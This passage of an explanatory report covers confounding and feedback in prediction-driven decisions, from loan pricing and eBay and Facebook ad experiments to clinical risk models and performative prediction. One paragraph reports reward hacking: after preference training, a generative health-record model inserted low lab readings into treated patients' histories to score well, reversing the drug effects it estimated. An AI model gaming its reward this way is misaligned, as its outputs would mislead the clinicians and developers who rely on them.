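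They divided the applicants into 16 segments by credit score, loan length and period, each with 690 to 4,495 records. At the 5% significance level, they found the flexible curve's rates suboptimal in 13 segments and the logistic curve's in 9. So the usual procedure often lost money, but in seven segments the test could not distinguish the logistic curve's rates from the best ones.

They also tried a method that corrects for confounding. It models how the lender set the rate from the applicant's characteristics, to calculate how likely each applicant was to receive the rate they were quoted (the *generalised propensity score*). It then predicts acceptance from the rate and this score, and averages the predictions over all applicants in the segment. The test rejected the resulting rates in only 2 segments. On average, the method recovered 70% of the profit lost by using the flexible curve and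 36% of that lost by using the logistic curve.

The correction relies on several assumptions:

- Among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the rate must be unrelated to how they would have responded to each possible rate.
- The lender must have quoted a wide enough range of rates to each kind of applicant (overlap).
- The equations for the lender's rates and the applicants' responses must be close enough to the truth.

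Bertsimas and Kallus defend the first assumption by arguing that their variables (credit score, loan amount, loan term, whether the car was new, whether the loan was a refinancing, and any previous rate) cover everything about the customer that could have influenced the quote. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The variables leave out competitors' rates and the prime rate, which they mention when describing the dataset and which could affect both the lender's quote and the applicant's answer. The recovered profits are estimates that depend on the same assumption, because nobody offered the new rates to real applicants.

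### What eBay's advertising was worth

Advertising allows a more direct check, because companies can switch it off in some places and see what happens. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports such a test at eBay, which was paying search engines to show its ads next to results for more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations.

Economists have usually worried that firms advertise more when they expect high sales, for example before Christmas. In search advertising, the searchers also partly determine how much a firm spends each day, because it pays only when somebody clicks. People who already intend to buy something from eBay are more likely to click an eBay ad, so their intentions raise both spending and sales, even if the ad has no effect.

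The clearest case is eBay's advertising on searches that include the word "eBay". In March 2012, the company stopped these ads on Yahoo! and Microsoft's search engine but kept them on Google as a comparison. About 99.5% of the clicks the ads would have drawn still arrived through the free search results. In a later test in Germany, eBay stopped these ads in a random half of the country's 16 states and found no measurable effect on sales.

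In the main experiment, which covered all the other keywords, eBay suspended the ads for 60 days in 68 of the 210 US market areas. The researchers drew candidate areas at random and then used an algorithm to divide them into test and comparison areas with similar sales histories, so the final assignment was not purely random. They compared the change in sales in the areas without ads with the change elsewhere.

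eBay credited a sale to ads if the buyer had clicked a paid link in the previous 24 hours. These sales fell by more than 72% in the test areas, but total sales hardly changed. The ads had raised total sales by an estimated 0.66%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Ordinary regressions on the data from before the experiment gave a completely different picture. Across areas and days, 10% more spending went with about 9% more revenue. After adjusting for differences between areas and between dates, it still went with 1.3% more. Blake and colleagues converted all these estimates into returns on investment, using public figures for eBay's US revenue and search spending because the internal ones were confidential:

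| Method | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Simple regression | 4,173% |
| Regression adjusted for area and date | 1,632% |
| Experiment | −63% (95% interval −124% to −3%) |

Each dollar of advertising brought in almost $43 of revenue according to the simple regression, but only 37 cents according to the experiment. Adjusting for area and date removed much of the bias, but the adjusted estimate would still have justified spending much more.

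The claim that the ads lost money is less certain than the claim that the regressions were wrong. Based on the public figures, the ads had to raise sales by 1.8% to pay for themselves, and the upper end of the experiment's 95% interval is about 1.75%. If spending was somewhat lower, the break-even point would fall within the interval. The estimate also covers only short-term sales. But no plausible correction of this kind would bring the experimental result close to 1,632%.

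The ads did increase new registrations and purchases by customers who had bought only one or two items in the previous year. They had no detectable effect on more frequent buyers, who accounted for most of the advertising spending. A well-known company like eBay has many such customers, so the returns may be different for a new business that few people have heard of.

### More than 5,000 variables at Facebook

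The eBay regressions adjusted only for place and date. Adjusting for detailed records of each user might have been enough. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested this in *Close Enough?* with 663 advertising experiments on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. Each experiment had a randomly chosen control group that could not see the ad, which gave them a reliable estimate of the ad's effect to compare against.

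They then imagined an advertiser with no control group. Among users eligible for the ad, they compared those who saw it with those who did not, and adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded features. These included age, interests, recent activity, past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how likely each user was to respond. One method, *propensity score matching*, grouped users by their estimated probability of seeing the ad and made the comparison within each group. The other, *double machine learning*, used one model to predict who would see the ad and another to predict who would respond, then combined the two in a way that limits bias from errors in either.

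The table gives the median *lift*, which is the percentage by which an ad increased the response among users who saw it.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overstated the median effect on final steps almost fivefold. The experiments measured 1,673 outcomes in total, often several per experiment. Estimates from double machine learning differed significantly from the experimental results for about 75% of these outcomes, and estimates from matching did for about 89%.

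Gordon and colleagues blame the failure more on the data than on the models. Facebook chooses ads through auctions that use constantly updated information about each user, and platforms typically do not keep the details of every auction. Even a dataset with thousands of columns therefore lacks some of the operator's reasons for showing an ad. Lack of overlap does not seem to be the main cause, because similar users often differed in whether they saw an ad through accidents such as when they logged on, whether the advertiser's daily budget had run out or how far they scrolled.

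The estimates were better for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser, and better when a larger share of eligible users had not seen the ad. The sample consists of advertisers who chose to run experiments, and others may differ. The results are still a serious reason for caution about the loan study, which adjusted for far fewer variables and had no experiment to check its result. But a loan quote may follow a simpler rule than an ad auction, which would make it easier to capture with a few variables.

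### Recent work on machine-learned demand

Research on price optimisation in 2025 and 2026 is divided on whether to treat confounded prices as a problem. In *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization*, Inokuma, Ikeda and Takano (2025) follow the usual two steps and look for the best limits to place on the recommended prices. They name the computation required and *optimistic bias* as the field's two main challenges. Optimistic bias arises because an optimiser tends to select prices at which the model happens to overestimate demand. It comes from estimation error and so shrinks as records accumulate, whereas bias from confounding persists.

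Their experiments cannot show the effect of confounding, because the simulated prices are drawn at random, independently of demand. One of their two methods chooses the limits by cross-validation, using one part of the data to find the best prices and another part to estimate the revenue from those prices. With a real company's records, both parts would come from the same pricing policy and share its bias.

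Other researchers do try to estimate the effect of changing the price. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) uses observational data to estimate what demand for airline extras would be at other prices, and sets prices based on those estimates. It also includes a live pilot that lasted several months. A pilot with a sound comparison group can reveal a bad price even if the assumptions behind the estimates were wrong.

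Gupta and Kamble (2026), in *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning*, address confounding between shops. A chain may have hundreds of shops but only two or three different prices in each, which is a reason to pool the data. They show that if managers price well, pooling can reverse the sign of the slope relating sales to price. Suppose an item costs two shops $10 each, and in both shops every dollar added to the price loses 10 sales a week. One shop's best price is $20, at which it sells 100 a week. The other has stronger demand, and its best price is $25, at which it sells 150. Across the two shops, each extra dollar goes with 10 more sales a week, although raising the price by a dollar in either shop would lose 10.

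Their method trains one model on many shops. The model's input includes all of a shop's prices, which carry information about how strong demand is. Training hides the sales at two of those prices and scores the model's prediction at one of them, picked at random. If the input identified the price to be scored, many wrong combinations of demand level and slope would predict sales there equally well. Because it does not, the model has to get both right.

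In simulations, this method beat pooled regression and other standard approaches when confounding was strong, but when confounding was weak, a standard approach could estimate the level of demand more accurately. On real retail data, the method improved predictions of sales at prices withheld from training, but this tested its forecasts, not the profit from new prices.

The method requires neither a record of every confounder nor an instrument (an outside source of price variation, which a later section covers). It assumes that demand is linear in price within each shop, and that each shop has charged at least two different prices whose timing was unrelated to temporary changes in demand. A chain that fixes its prices in advance could satisfy the second condition, but a manager who adjusts the price to each week's demand would violate it.

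## What goes wrong with medical treatments?

eBay could find out what its advertising was worth by switching the ads off in some places. Hospitals can rarely withhold a treatment for that purpose, so clinical prediction models usually come from records of ordinary care, in which doctors treated the patients who seemed to need it. Other doctors then use the predicted risks to decide whom to treat. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe three common ways of handling treatment in such a model. Its builders may include treatment as a predictor, use only treated or only untreated patients, or ignore treatment altogether. Any of these can mislead a doctor who is deciding whether to treat.

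### Treatment as a predictor

The PREDICT study used the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand to model the risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. One input is whether the person takes medication to lower blood pressure. Van Geloven and colleagues consider a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes the medication. The model predicts a risk of 11% for her. If the medication entry changes to "no" and everything else stays the same, the predicted risk falls to 8%.

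This is no reason for her to stop taking the tablets. The 8% comes from people who were not on medication, many of whom had never needed it. The likely confounder is earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out. These episodes lead doctors to prescribe the drug and also raise the risk of heart disease.

Holding her blood pressure at 120 creates another problem. The drug lowers blood pressure, so her reading would probably rise if she stopped taking it, but the model compares her with women whose reading is 120 without treatment.

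The "no" entry would answer the question of what happens if she stops only if the model's other inputs formed a *valid adjustment set*, meaning that holding them fixed leaves only the causal effect of the treatment. This requires three things:

- The other inputs must account for all the confounding.
- None of them may be a consequence of the treatment.
- The way people entered the dataset must not create a link between treatment and outcome.

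Researchers usually choose predictors to make forecasts accurate, and an accurate set has no particular reason to meet these requirements.

A model of death from covid-19 shows how adjusting for a consequence of the exposure can mislead. It used the OpenSAFELY platform, which holds the primary care records of more than 17 million adults in the UK. With the other predictors held fixed, current smokers had a lower death rate than non-smokers. The researchers warned against a causal reading, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first took the result to mean that smoking was protective. France almost left smokers out of its policies for shielding people at high risk.

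The other predictors included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. If smoking kills covid patients partly by damaging their lungs, a comparison of smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs misses that part of the harm. This can shrink the apparent effect to zero, but it does not explain why smoking would look beneficial.

A reversal can occur if something else, such as a genetic susceptibility, causes both lung disease and death from covid. Suppose half of all people smoke, half are susceptible, and the two are unrelated. Everyone who smokes or is susceptible gets lung disease, and nobody else does. The risk of dying from covid is 2% for susceptible people and 1% for others, whether or not they smoke. Among people with lung disease, every non-smoker is susceptible, so their risk is 2%. Only half the smokers are susceptible, so their risk is 1.5%. Smoking appears to cut the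 risk of death by a quarter, although it has no effect on it. Lung disease is a *collider*, a variable that two others both affect, and holding it fixed creates an association between smoking and susceptibility.

A model can include consequences of an exposure even when all its inputs date from the same moment. People who smoke today have usually smoked for years, and people on a drug today have often taken it for some time, so the consequences are already in their records.

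Entry into the dataset can also be a collider. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a phone app that collects data on exercise and covid infection. In their example, people are more likely to use the app if they exercise little, or if they have symptoms or were recently exposed to the virus. A keen runner who uses the app is therefore more likely than other users to have joined because of symptoms or exposure. Among users, exercise will be positively correlated with infection even if it doesn't affect the risk of infection.

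### Using only treated or only untreated patients

Building the model from untreated patients alone, to estimate the risk without a drug, leaves the same problems because it selects the same people as entering "no" for the treatment. A PREDICT model built only from people who were not taking blood pressure medication would still have given the woman a risk of around 8%.

Excluding people who start treatment later makes the comparison worse. Someone who has a heart attack in the first year had only that year in which to start the drug, while someone who stays well for five years had all five. The exclusion therefore removes more of the people who stayed well, so the untreated group looks less healthy than it was. Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*.

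A model built only on treated patients has a different problem, which is that it has no data on how patients fare without the treatment. A systematic review cited by van Geloven and colleagues found 58 studies of models that predict outcomes for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated primary aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

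That decision depends on the difference between the risk with ECMO and the risk without it, and these models estimate at most the risk with ECMO. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of dying with ECMO and a 90% chance without it, while another has a 20% chance with it and a 15% chance without it. The first patient should get ECMO, but a doctor who saw only the 60% and 20% figures might well give it to the second. Even those figures may not apply to new patients, because the patients in the records were ones doctors had already judged suitable for ECMO.

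A similar example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. Its developers used data only from patients who had undergone surgery, but some people have suggested using it to decide whether to operate.

### Ignoring treatment

A model can also leave treatment out and include every patient. If v stands for what the model knows about a patient and X for the treatment, it then estimates

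E[Y | v] = Σ_x P(x | v) · E[Y | x, v]

This is the average risk across treatments, weighted by how often doctors gave each treatment to similar patients. van Geloven and colleagues call it the risk "under current care". A low figure can mean that the patient would be in little danger even without treatment, or that the patient would be in great danger without it but doctors usually treat such patients effectively.

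The best-known example comes from a 1990s project to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients admitted to 78 US hospitals. About 11% of them died. Among the roughly 30% of test-set patients that each method rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. A neural network improved little after about 3,000 training cases, so more of the same records would hardly have helped.

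All the patients in these records had received hospital care. Cooper and colleagues said that using the predictions to send people home meant assuming that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They ruled out randomly assigning patients to home or hospital because it would have kept some severely ill people out of hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had stated the same assumption about the same data in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). One of their rule sets labelled 35% of the test patients "low risk", and 99% of that group survived. This result shows that the rules could find people who do well in hospital, but it doesn't show that those people didn't need hospital care.

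*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule-learning program that, on one dataset, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule was true of the records because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher, so a hospital that followed the rule could have sent home some of the people who most needed to be admitted.

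The following invented figures show how this can happen:

| Patients | Share in intensive care | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths on ordinary wards | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 80% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 3% | 12% | 11.1% |

In this example, asthma makes death more likely under either kind of care, but patients with asthma die less often overall because most of them get the better kind. A model that ignores treatment would learn only the last column. Even the whole table cannot show how many patients would die if they were treated at home, because none of them were. Reweighting the inpatient records cannot make up for this complete lack of overlap.

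Accounts of the case differ on which part they call the confounder. In *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) use the term for the hospital's treatment policy. In this report's terms, asthma is a confounder, care is the controlled input, and the policy is the arrow from asthma to care. Chen and colleagues also warn that adding the missing variable to the model may not be enough, because a variable that lies between a treatment and its outcome needs different handling from one that precedes both.

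The doctors' explanation for the asthma pattern was a judgement, not a measurement. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account on a conference site of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that they thought these patients "probably" went straight to hospital or even to intensive care. They also suggested that people with asthma pay closer attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. If so, some of the lower risk might come from early arrival rather than intensive care. Sending such patients home would still be dangerous, but it is hard to say how much their risk would rise.

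### Finding and fixing the asthma rule

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. But the team decided not to use the networks on patients. It assumed that they had also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. The team could have corrected that pattern, but it had no way to find out what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. It chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern but in a form that anyone could see and change.

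Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model on the 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect each score as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with lung disease or past chest pain, like those with asthma, got earlier and more aggressive care. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Doctors probably order that test less often for patients who look healthy.

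Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts delete or redraw a graph like the one for asthma. This is better than leaving the graph alone, but it does not supply the missing information. Deleting the graph treats asthma as harmless. Redrawing it to show a higher risk requires a number, which the inpatient records cannot provide. Part of the pattern may also remain in the model through other inputs that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing.

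Inspection works best when the error contradicts something the doctors already know. They noticed the asthma rule because it had the wrong sign. If good care had halved the apparent danger of some other condition, the graph would have looked reasonable. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that when tools explain a complex model by ranking the importance of its inputs, people can misread those rankings as causes just as easily as they misread regression coefficients.

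### Treatment that starts after the prediction

Treatment can affect a model's risk predictions even when nobody in the dataset is receiving it at the start. QRISK3 predicts a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and doctors in the UK use it to decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. Its developers ignored that some people started taking statins during the follow-up period. The model therefore predicts risk under the prescribing habits of the time, and a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people later took statins.

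Suppose 20% of a group would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years without statins. If 60% of the group start taking statins right away and the drug cuts their risk by a quarter, the recorded rate will be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 15% = 17%. A doctor who reads 17% as the risk without treatment underestimates that risk by three percentage points. The more often doctors prescribed statins to a given kind of patient, the larger this error is. The predictions can also go out of date once doctors act on them, as the next section discusses.

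### Predicting under each option

van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide treatment should estimate the patient's risk under each option being considered. They call this *prediction under interventions*. The target is then E[Y | do(X=x), v], not the E[Y | v] of a model that ignores treatment. For statins, the model would give one risk if the patient starts now and another if the patient does not start at all during the next ten years. The difference between them is what the doctor needs to know.

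The target has to specify when treatment happens as well as which treatment is given. Someone who has taken a drug for years, someone who starts today and someone who starts in three years can all count as "treated", but their risks may differ. The model's developers therefore need to know when each person started and stopped treatment.

Ordinary predictive methods are enough when the data come from a randomised trial, because chance determined who got which treatment. But trials often admit only a narrow range of patients and are too small to predict individual risk well. With observational records, developers must use causal methods and need data on everything that confounds the treatment, including factors that change over time. Testing the model is also harder, because the outcome without statins is missing for everyone who took them. Simply comparing predictions with what happened to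 patients therefore does not test how well the model predicts risk without treatment.

Some existing risk models can still be useful. Patients can use their predictions to learn what to expect under the care they are likely to get, and hospitals can use them to plan. For models that guide treatment, van Geloven and colleagues recommend a trial in which some hospitals use the model and others continue as before. Cooper and colleagues had proposed a similar trial for pneumonia, in which doctors would be randomly chosen to have access to the model.

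### Forcing a drug into a generated history

Some newer models seem to offer predictions for each treatment directly. They generate a patient's possible future one event at a time, much as a language model generates text, so a user can insert a drug and see what the model predicts next. Sainsbury and colleagues tested whether such predictions agree with known pharmacology. They trained FlatASCEND, a model with 14.5 million parameters, on MIMIC-IV, a public database with about 425,000 admissions to one hospital. The model represents each event, such as a drug or a test result, as a single token. It records test results only as quintiles, from the lowest fifth of values to the highest.

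For each comparison, the researchers took 500 patients (443 in one case) and cut off each patient's history just before the first record of a particular drug. They added that drug to one copy of the history and a comparator to another. They then used the model to generate many continuations of each copy, preventing it from adding other drugs of the same class, and measured how the outcome differed between the two sets.

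| Drug and outcome | Difference | Assessment by Sainsbury and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, clotting time (INR) | +0.052 quintiles | Correct drug effect |
| Steroids, glucose | +0.119 quintiles | Correct drug effect |
| Furosemide rather than spironolactone, potassium | −0.061 quintiles | Correct drug effect |
| Diuretics, potassium | −0.040 quintiles | Correct drug effect |
| Vasopressors, death | +6.9 points | Matches prescribing pattern |
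| Statins in sepsis, death | −0.4 points | Matches prescribing pattern |
| Insulin, glucose | +0.104 quintiles | Wrong |
| Anticoagulants as a class, clotting time (INR) | −0.011 quintiles | Wrong |
| Steroids in sepsis, death | +1.4 points | Wrong |
| Statins, glucose | +0.012 quintiles | Wrong (should be zero) |

The two copies start from the same history, so the insulin result cannot come from comparing healthier patients with sicker ones during the test. It comes from the training records, in which insulin is associated with high glucose. The model treats an insulin token that a researcher inserted exactly like one that staff recorded, so it predicts as though X had been observed, even though the researcher set it.

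Sainsbury and colleagues count the first six results as correct, though they regard the four drug effects as stronger evidence. For someone choosing a treatment, however, the vasopressor result should count as an error because it reflects confounding by indication. Anyone who took the extra 6.9 points as an effect of the drug might withhold it from a patient who needs it.

The four correct drug effects also need some caution. Steroids do raise glucose, but doctors often give them to very ill patients, whose glucose may be high anyway, so confounding could also produce the correct sign. The test also checks only the direction of an effect, so a model can pass while being far off on the size.

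To see whether the results depended on the individual patient, the researchers repeated three comparisons after shuffling the events in each history. They left the first two tokens in place and changed only the order of the rest. This test used 200 patients and fewer continuations.

| Drug and outcome | Normal order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Steroids, glucose | +0.155 | +0.077 |
| Diuretics, potassium | −0.048 | −0.022 |
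| Insulin, glucose | +0.047 | +0.054 |

Shuffling roughly halved the two correct effects but left the insulin effect about the same. Sainsbury and colleagues conclude that the correct effects depend on the patient's clinical state, while the insulin error is a general bias from the training data. This is plausible, but it rests on only three comparisons. The insulin effect in the normal order was also less than half its value in the main test, so the choice of patients and the smaller number of continuations can matter as much as the shuffling.

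The researchers then tried to improve the model's estimates of drug effects with *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour outputs that score better on some measure. They used a version of the model trained on a private registry of about 61,000 people with diabetes. Before the extra training, it got the direction right in all three comparisons between diabetes drugs. After the training, it got none right, even in the best of four attempts. One odds ratio went from 0.98, slightly on the correct side of 1, to 2.03, on the wrong side.

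The researchers blame the scoring. Both the reward and the final test were based on the same kinds of laboratory results, and the model learned to insert low readings into the treated patients' histories instead of generating a plausible response to the drug. They do not make clear why this reversed the effects instead of exaggerating them. The three original effects were also small, with odds ratios between 0.92 and 0.98, so there was little effect to preserve. Still, the episode shows that rewarding a model for better-looking laboratory results does not teach it what a drug does. The researchers suggest using laboratory results for the reward and events such as strokes or deaths for the test.

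FlatASCEND is a small model described in a preprint, and the main results come from one hospital. On a second dataset of about 19,000 outpatients, it got the direction right in five of seven comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. It got the direction wrong for insulin there too. The usual measures of realism would not have revealed the problem. On most of them, a crude model that chose each event based only on the previous one did as well as FlatASCEND or better.

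Sainsbury and colleagues mention two larger models of health records, RAVEN (144 million parameters) and NEP (1 to 8 billion), but did not test them. RAVEN predicts what will happen at the next visit, and NEP produces patient summaries for other programs to use. Neither generates a long series of events, so the same test does not apply to them directly. As with the shop's prices, making the model larger would probably not be enough to correct the sign for insulin, though fuller records of what the staff knew might correct it.

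## What happens once predictions change the decisions?

QRISK3's predictions of heart disease reflect how often doctors prescribed statins when its data were collected. If the predictions change who gets statins, they also change how many people develop heart disease, and the old records no longer describe the patients the model is used on.

Even a correct estimate of the input's past effect can mislead if the rest of the system responds to the new policy, which is a different problem from confounding.

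### Relationships that depend on the policy

The economist Trygve Haavelmo described the problem in 1944. Tests on a flat, dry road would give an accurate relationship between the pressure on a car's accelerator and its top speed, but that relationship could fail if any part of the car changed. Haavelmo called a relationship *autonomous* to the extent that it still holds when other parts of the system change. The physics of engines is more autonomous than the relationship found in the tests, because it also applies to the altered car.

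Robert Lucas turned this into a criticism of economic policy advice in 1976. Economists then used large models that treated behavioural parameters, such as the share of income people spend, as fixed. Lucas argued that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so these parameters depend on the policy rule. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

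Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of inflation above that. For years the central bank aims for 2% inflation and misses at random, so people expect 2%. The records then fit the line

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

An adviser who trusts this line might recommend 6% inflation to bring unemployment down to 3%. That might work briefly, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%.

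The bank's misses were random, so nothing confounds these records, and the slope correctly measures the effect of an unexpected point of inflation. The fitted relationship fails because its intercept, 6, is 5 plus half the bank's old target. A relationship between unemployment and *unexpected* inflation would still have held after the change. Lucas similarly wanted economists to model the preferences and technology behind people's decisions, because these should depend less on policy, though that is also an assumption.

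### When a model changes its own data

When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes it predicts. A bank may charge applicants more interest when its model predicts a high risk of default, and the extra interest makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that followed.

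The central idea is that the data distribution depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of the data after someone deploys that model. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from D. There are then two different senses in which a model can be the best one:

- A *performatively stable* model minimises Risk(θ, D) on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data gives the same model again.
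- A *performatively optimal* model minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)). Compared with every other model, each judged on the data that it would produce, it has the lowest loss.

Suppose a bank cannot tell its applicants apart, so its model is a single number p, the predicted probability of default. A higher p leads to higher interest rates, which cause more defaults, so the actual default rate is 0.10 + 0.5p. The bank starts with records in which 10% defaulted, and its first model predicts 10%. Defaults rise to 15%, so the second model predicts 15%, and defaults rise to 17.5%. The predictions converge to 20%, at which 20% of applicants default.

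That model is stable and looks perfectly accurate on average, but it has doubled the default rate. It also doesn't minimize the average loss. With squared error, that loss simplifies to 0.10 + 0.3p, which is 0.16 at the stable point and 0.10 if the bank predicts zero. Predicting zero is wrong for the 10% who default, but the overall error is lower because fewer people default.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

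ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ around its minimum, and its slope can change by at most β per unit change in the parameters or the data. A unit shift in the data can then move the retrained parameters by at most β/γ. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. In the bank example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time.

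The condition guarantees convergence but does little to ensure a good result. The parameters of the stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the bank example, this limit is 50 percentage points and the actual gap is 20. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, warns that retraining can settle on the stable model with the highest possible performative loss.

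Even a performatively optimal model may lead to bad decisions, because the loss usually measures accuracy. Suppose the default rate always equals the prediction. Predictions of 0% and 100% then both have no error, so a bank that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer 0%. Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against building voters' reactions into an election forecast to make it more accurate, because a forecast should be simple enough to audit and free of attempts to manipulate voters.

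Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could account for the effect of interest rates by predicting default at each possible rate. But if the bank always sets the rate from the model's prediction, applicants with the same features will all get the same rate. Its records will then lack overlap, so the bank cannot separate the rate's effect on default from that of the features.

### A harmful model that still predicts well

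A model can do harm the first time someone uses it, before any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) considers a hospital that used to treat either all patients of a certain kind or none of them. After adopting a model that sorts these patients into two groups, the hospital treats only those whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold.

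Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because of its side effects, a medical centre decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. Fast-growing tumours, however, respond better to radiation. The following figures are invented:

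| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors when all got radiotherapy | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 50% | 50 | 30 |
| All | 200 | | 120 | 100 |

In this example, radiotherapy has no effect on survival for patients with slow-growing tumours but raises it from 30% to 50% for those with fast-growing ones. The new rule withdraws radiotherapy from exactly the patients it helped, and 20 more people die within six months. Yet the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, with its AUC (counting ties as half) rising from 0.60 to 0.70.

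Every patient in the old records got radiotherapy, so the predictions were correct for patients who get it. But the records, like the data for the ECMO models built only on treated patients, contained no evidence of what would happen to anyone who went without treatment. As with inflation, confounding did not cause the failure.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall in such a setting if treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome in either group. The proof assumes the mix of patients stays the same and no group's outcome is certain. The model does harm whenever the new rule withdraws a treatment that helped a group or introduces one that harms it. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on old data, so a good validation result does not rule out harm.

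Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens and falls if it narrows. Whether a wider gap is good news depends on which group changed:

| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
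| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, and the harm did not require extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. Their setting is much simpler than most hospitals, since the proof covers a single yes-or-no feature and a past policy that treated everyone alike. It therefore does not extend to a policy like the sliding scale for insulin. Still, a stable or rising AUC cannot by itself show that a model is safe.

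### What calibration can reveal

*Calibration* is a different measure of accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted probability of 50%, half have the outcome, and the same holds for every other predicted probability. The radiotherapy model was calibrated on the old records. It is no longer calibrated under the new rule, because 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive instead of the predicted 50%.

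Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, the treatment did not change or has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it changed no group's outcomes.

That conclusion goes slightly too far, because changing a treatment can help patients without changing their survival. Suppose the centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

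A loss of calibration therefore shows that something changed, but not that the model failed. The direction of the error is more informative. Because the model's predictions matched the old survival rates, the drop from 50% to 30% compares survival before and after the change. If nothing else changed, the drop measures the harm, but in practice other policies and the mix of patients often change at the same time.

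Van Amsterdam and colleagues discuss guidance from US and European medical regulators that concentrates on monitoring a model's predictive performance. They argue for monitoring treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well, and consider a randomised trial of the model's use the most reliable check.

### When a successful warning looks wrong

Some models lose accuracy because people act successfully on their predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment prevents the drop in pressure, the warning looks like a false alarm.

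Suppose staff treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 40%, and treatment halves the risk. If the model correctly gives 100 patients a 60% risk, staff treat them all and only 30 develop low blood pressure, so the model appears to overstate the risk twofold. Retraining on these patients would lower the prediction to 30%. Staff would then treat none of the next 100 similar patients, and 60 would develop low blood pressure. Retraining on that group would raise the prediction to 60% again, and the cycle would repeat.

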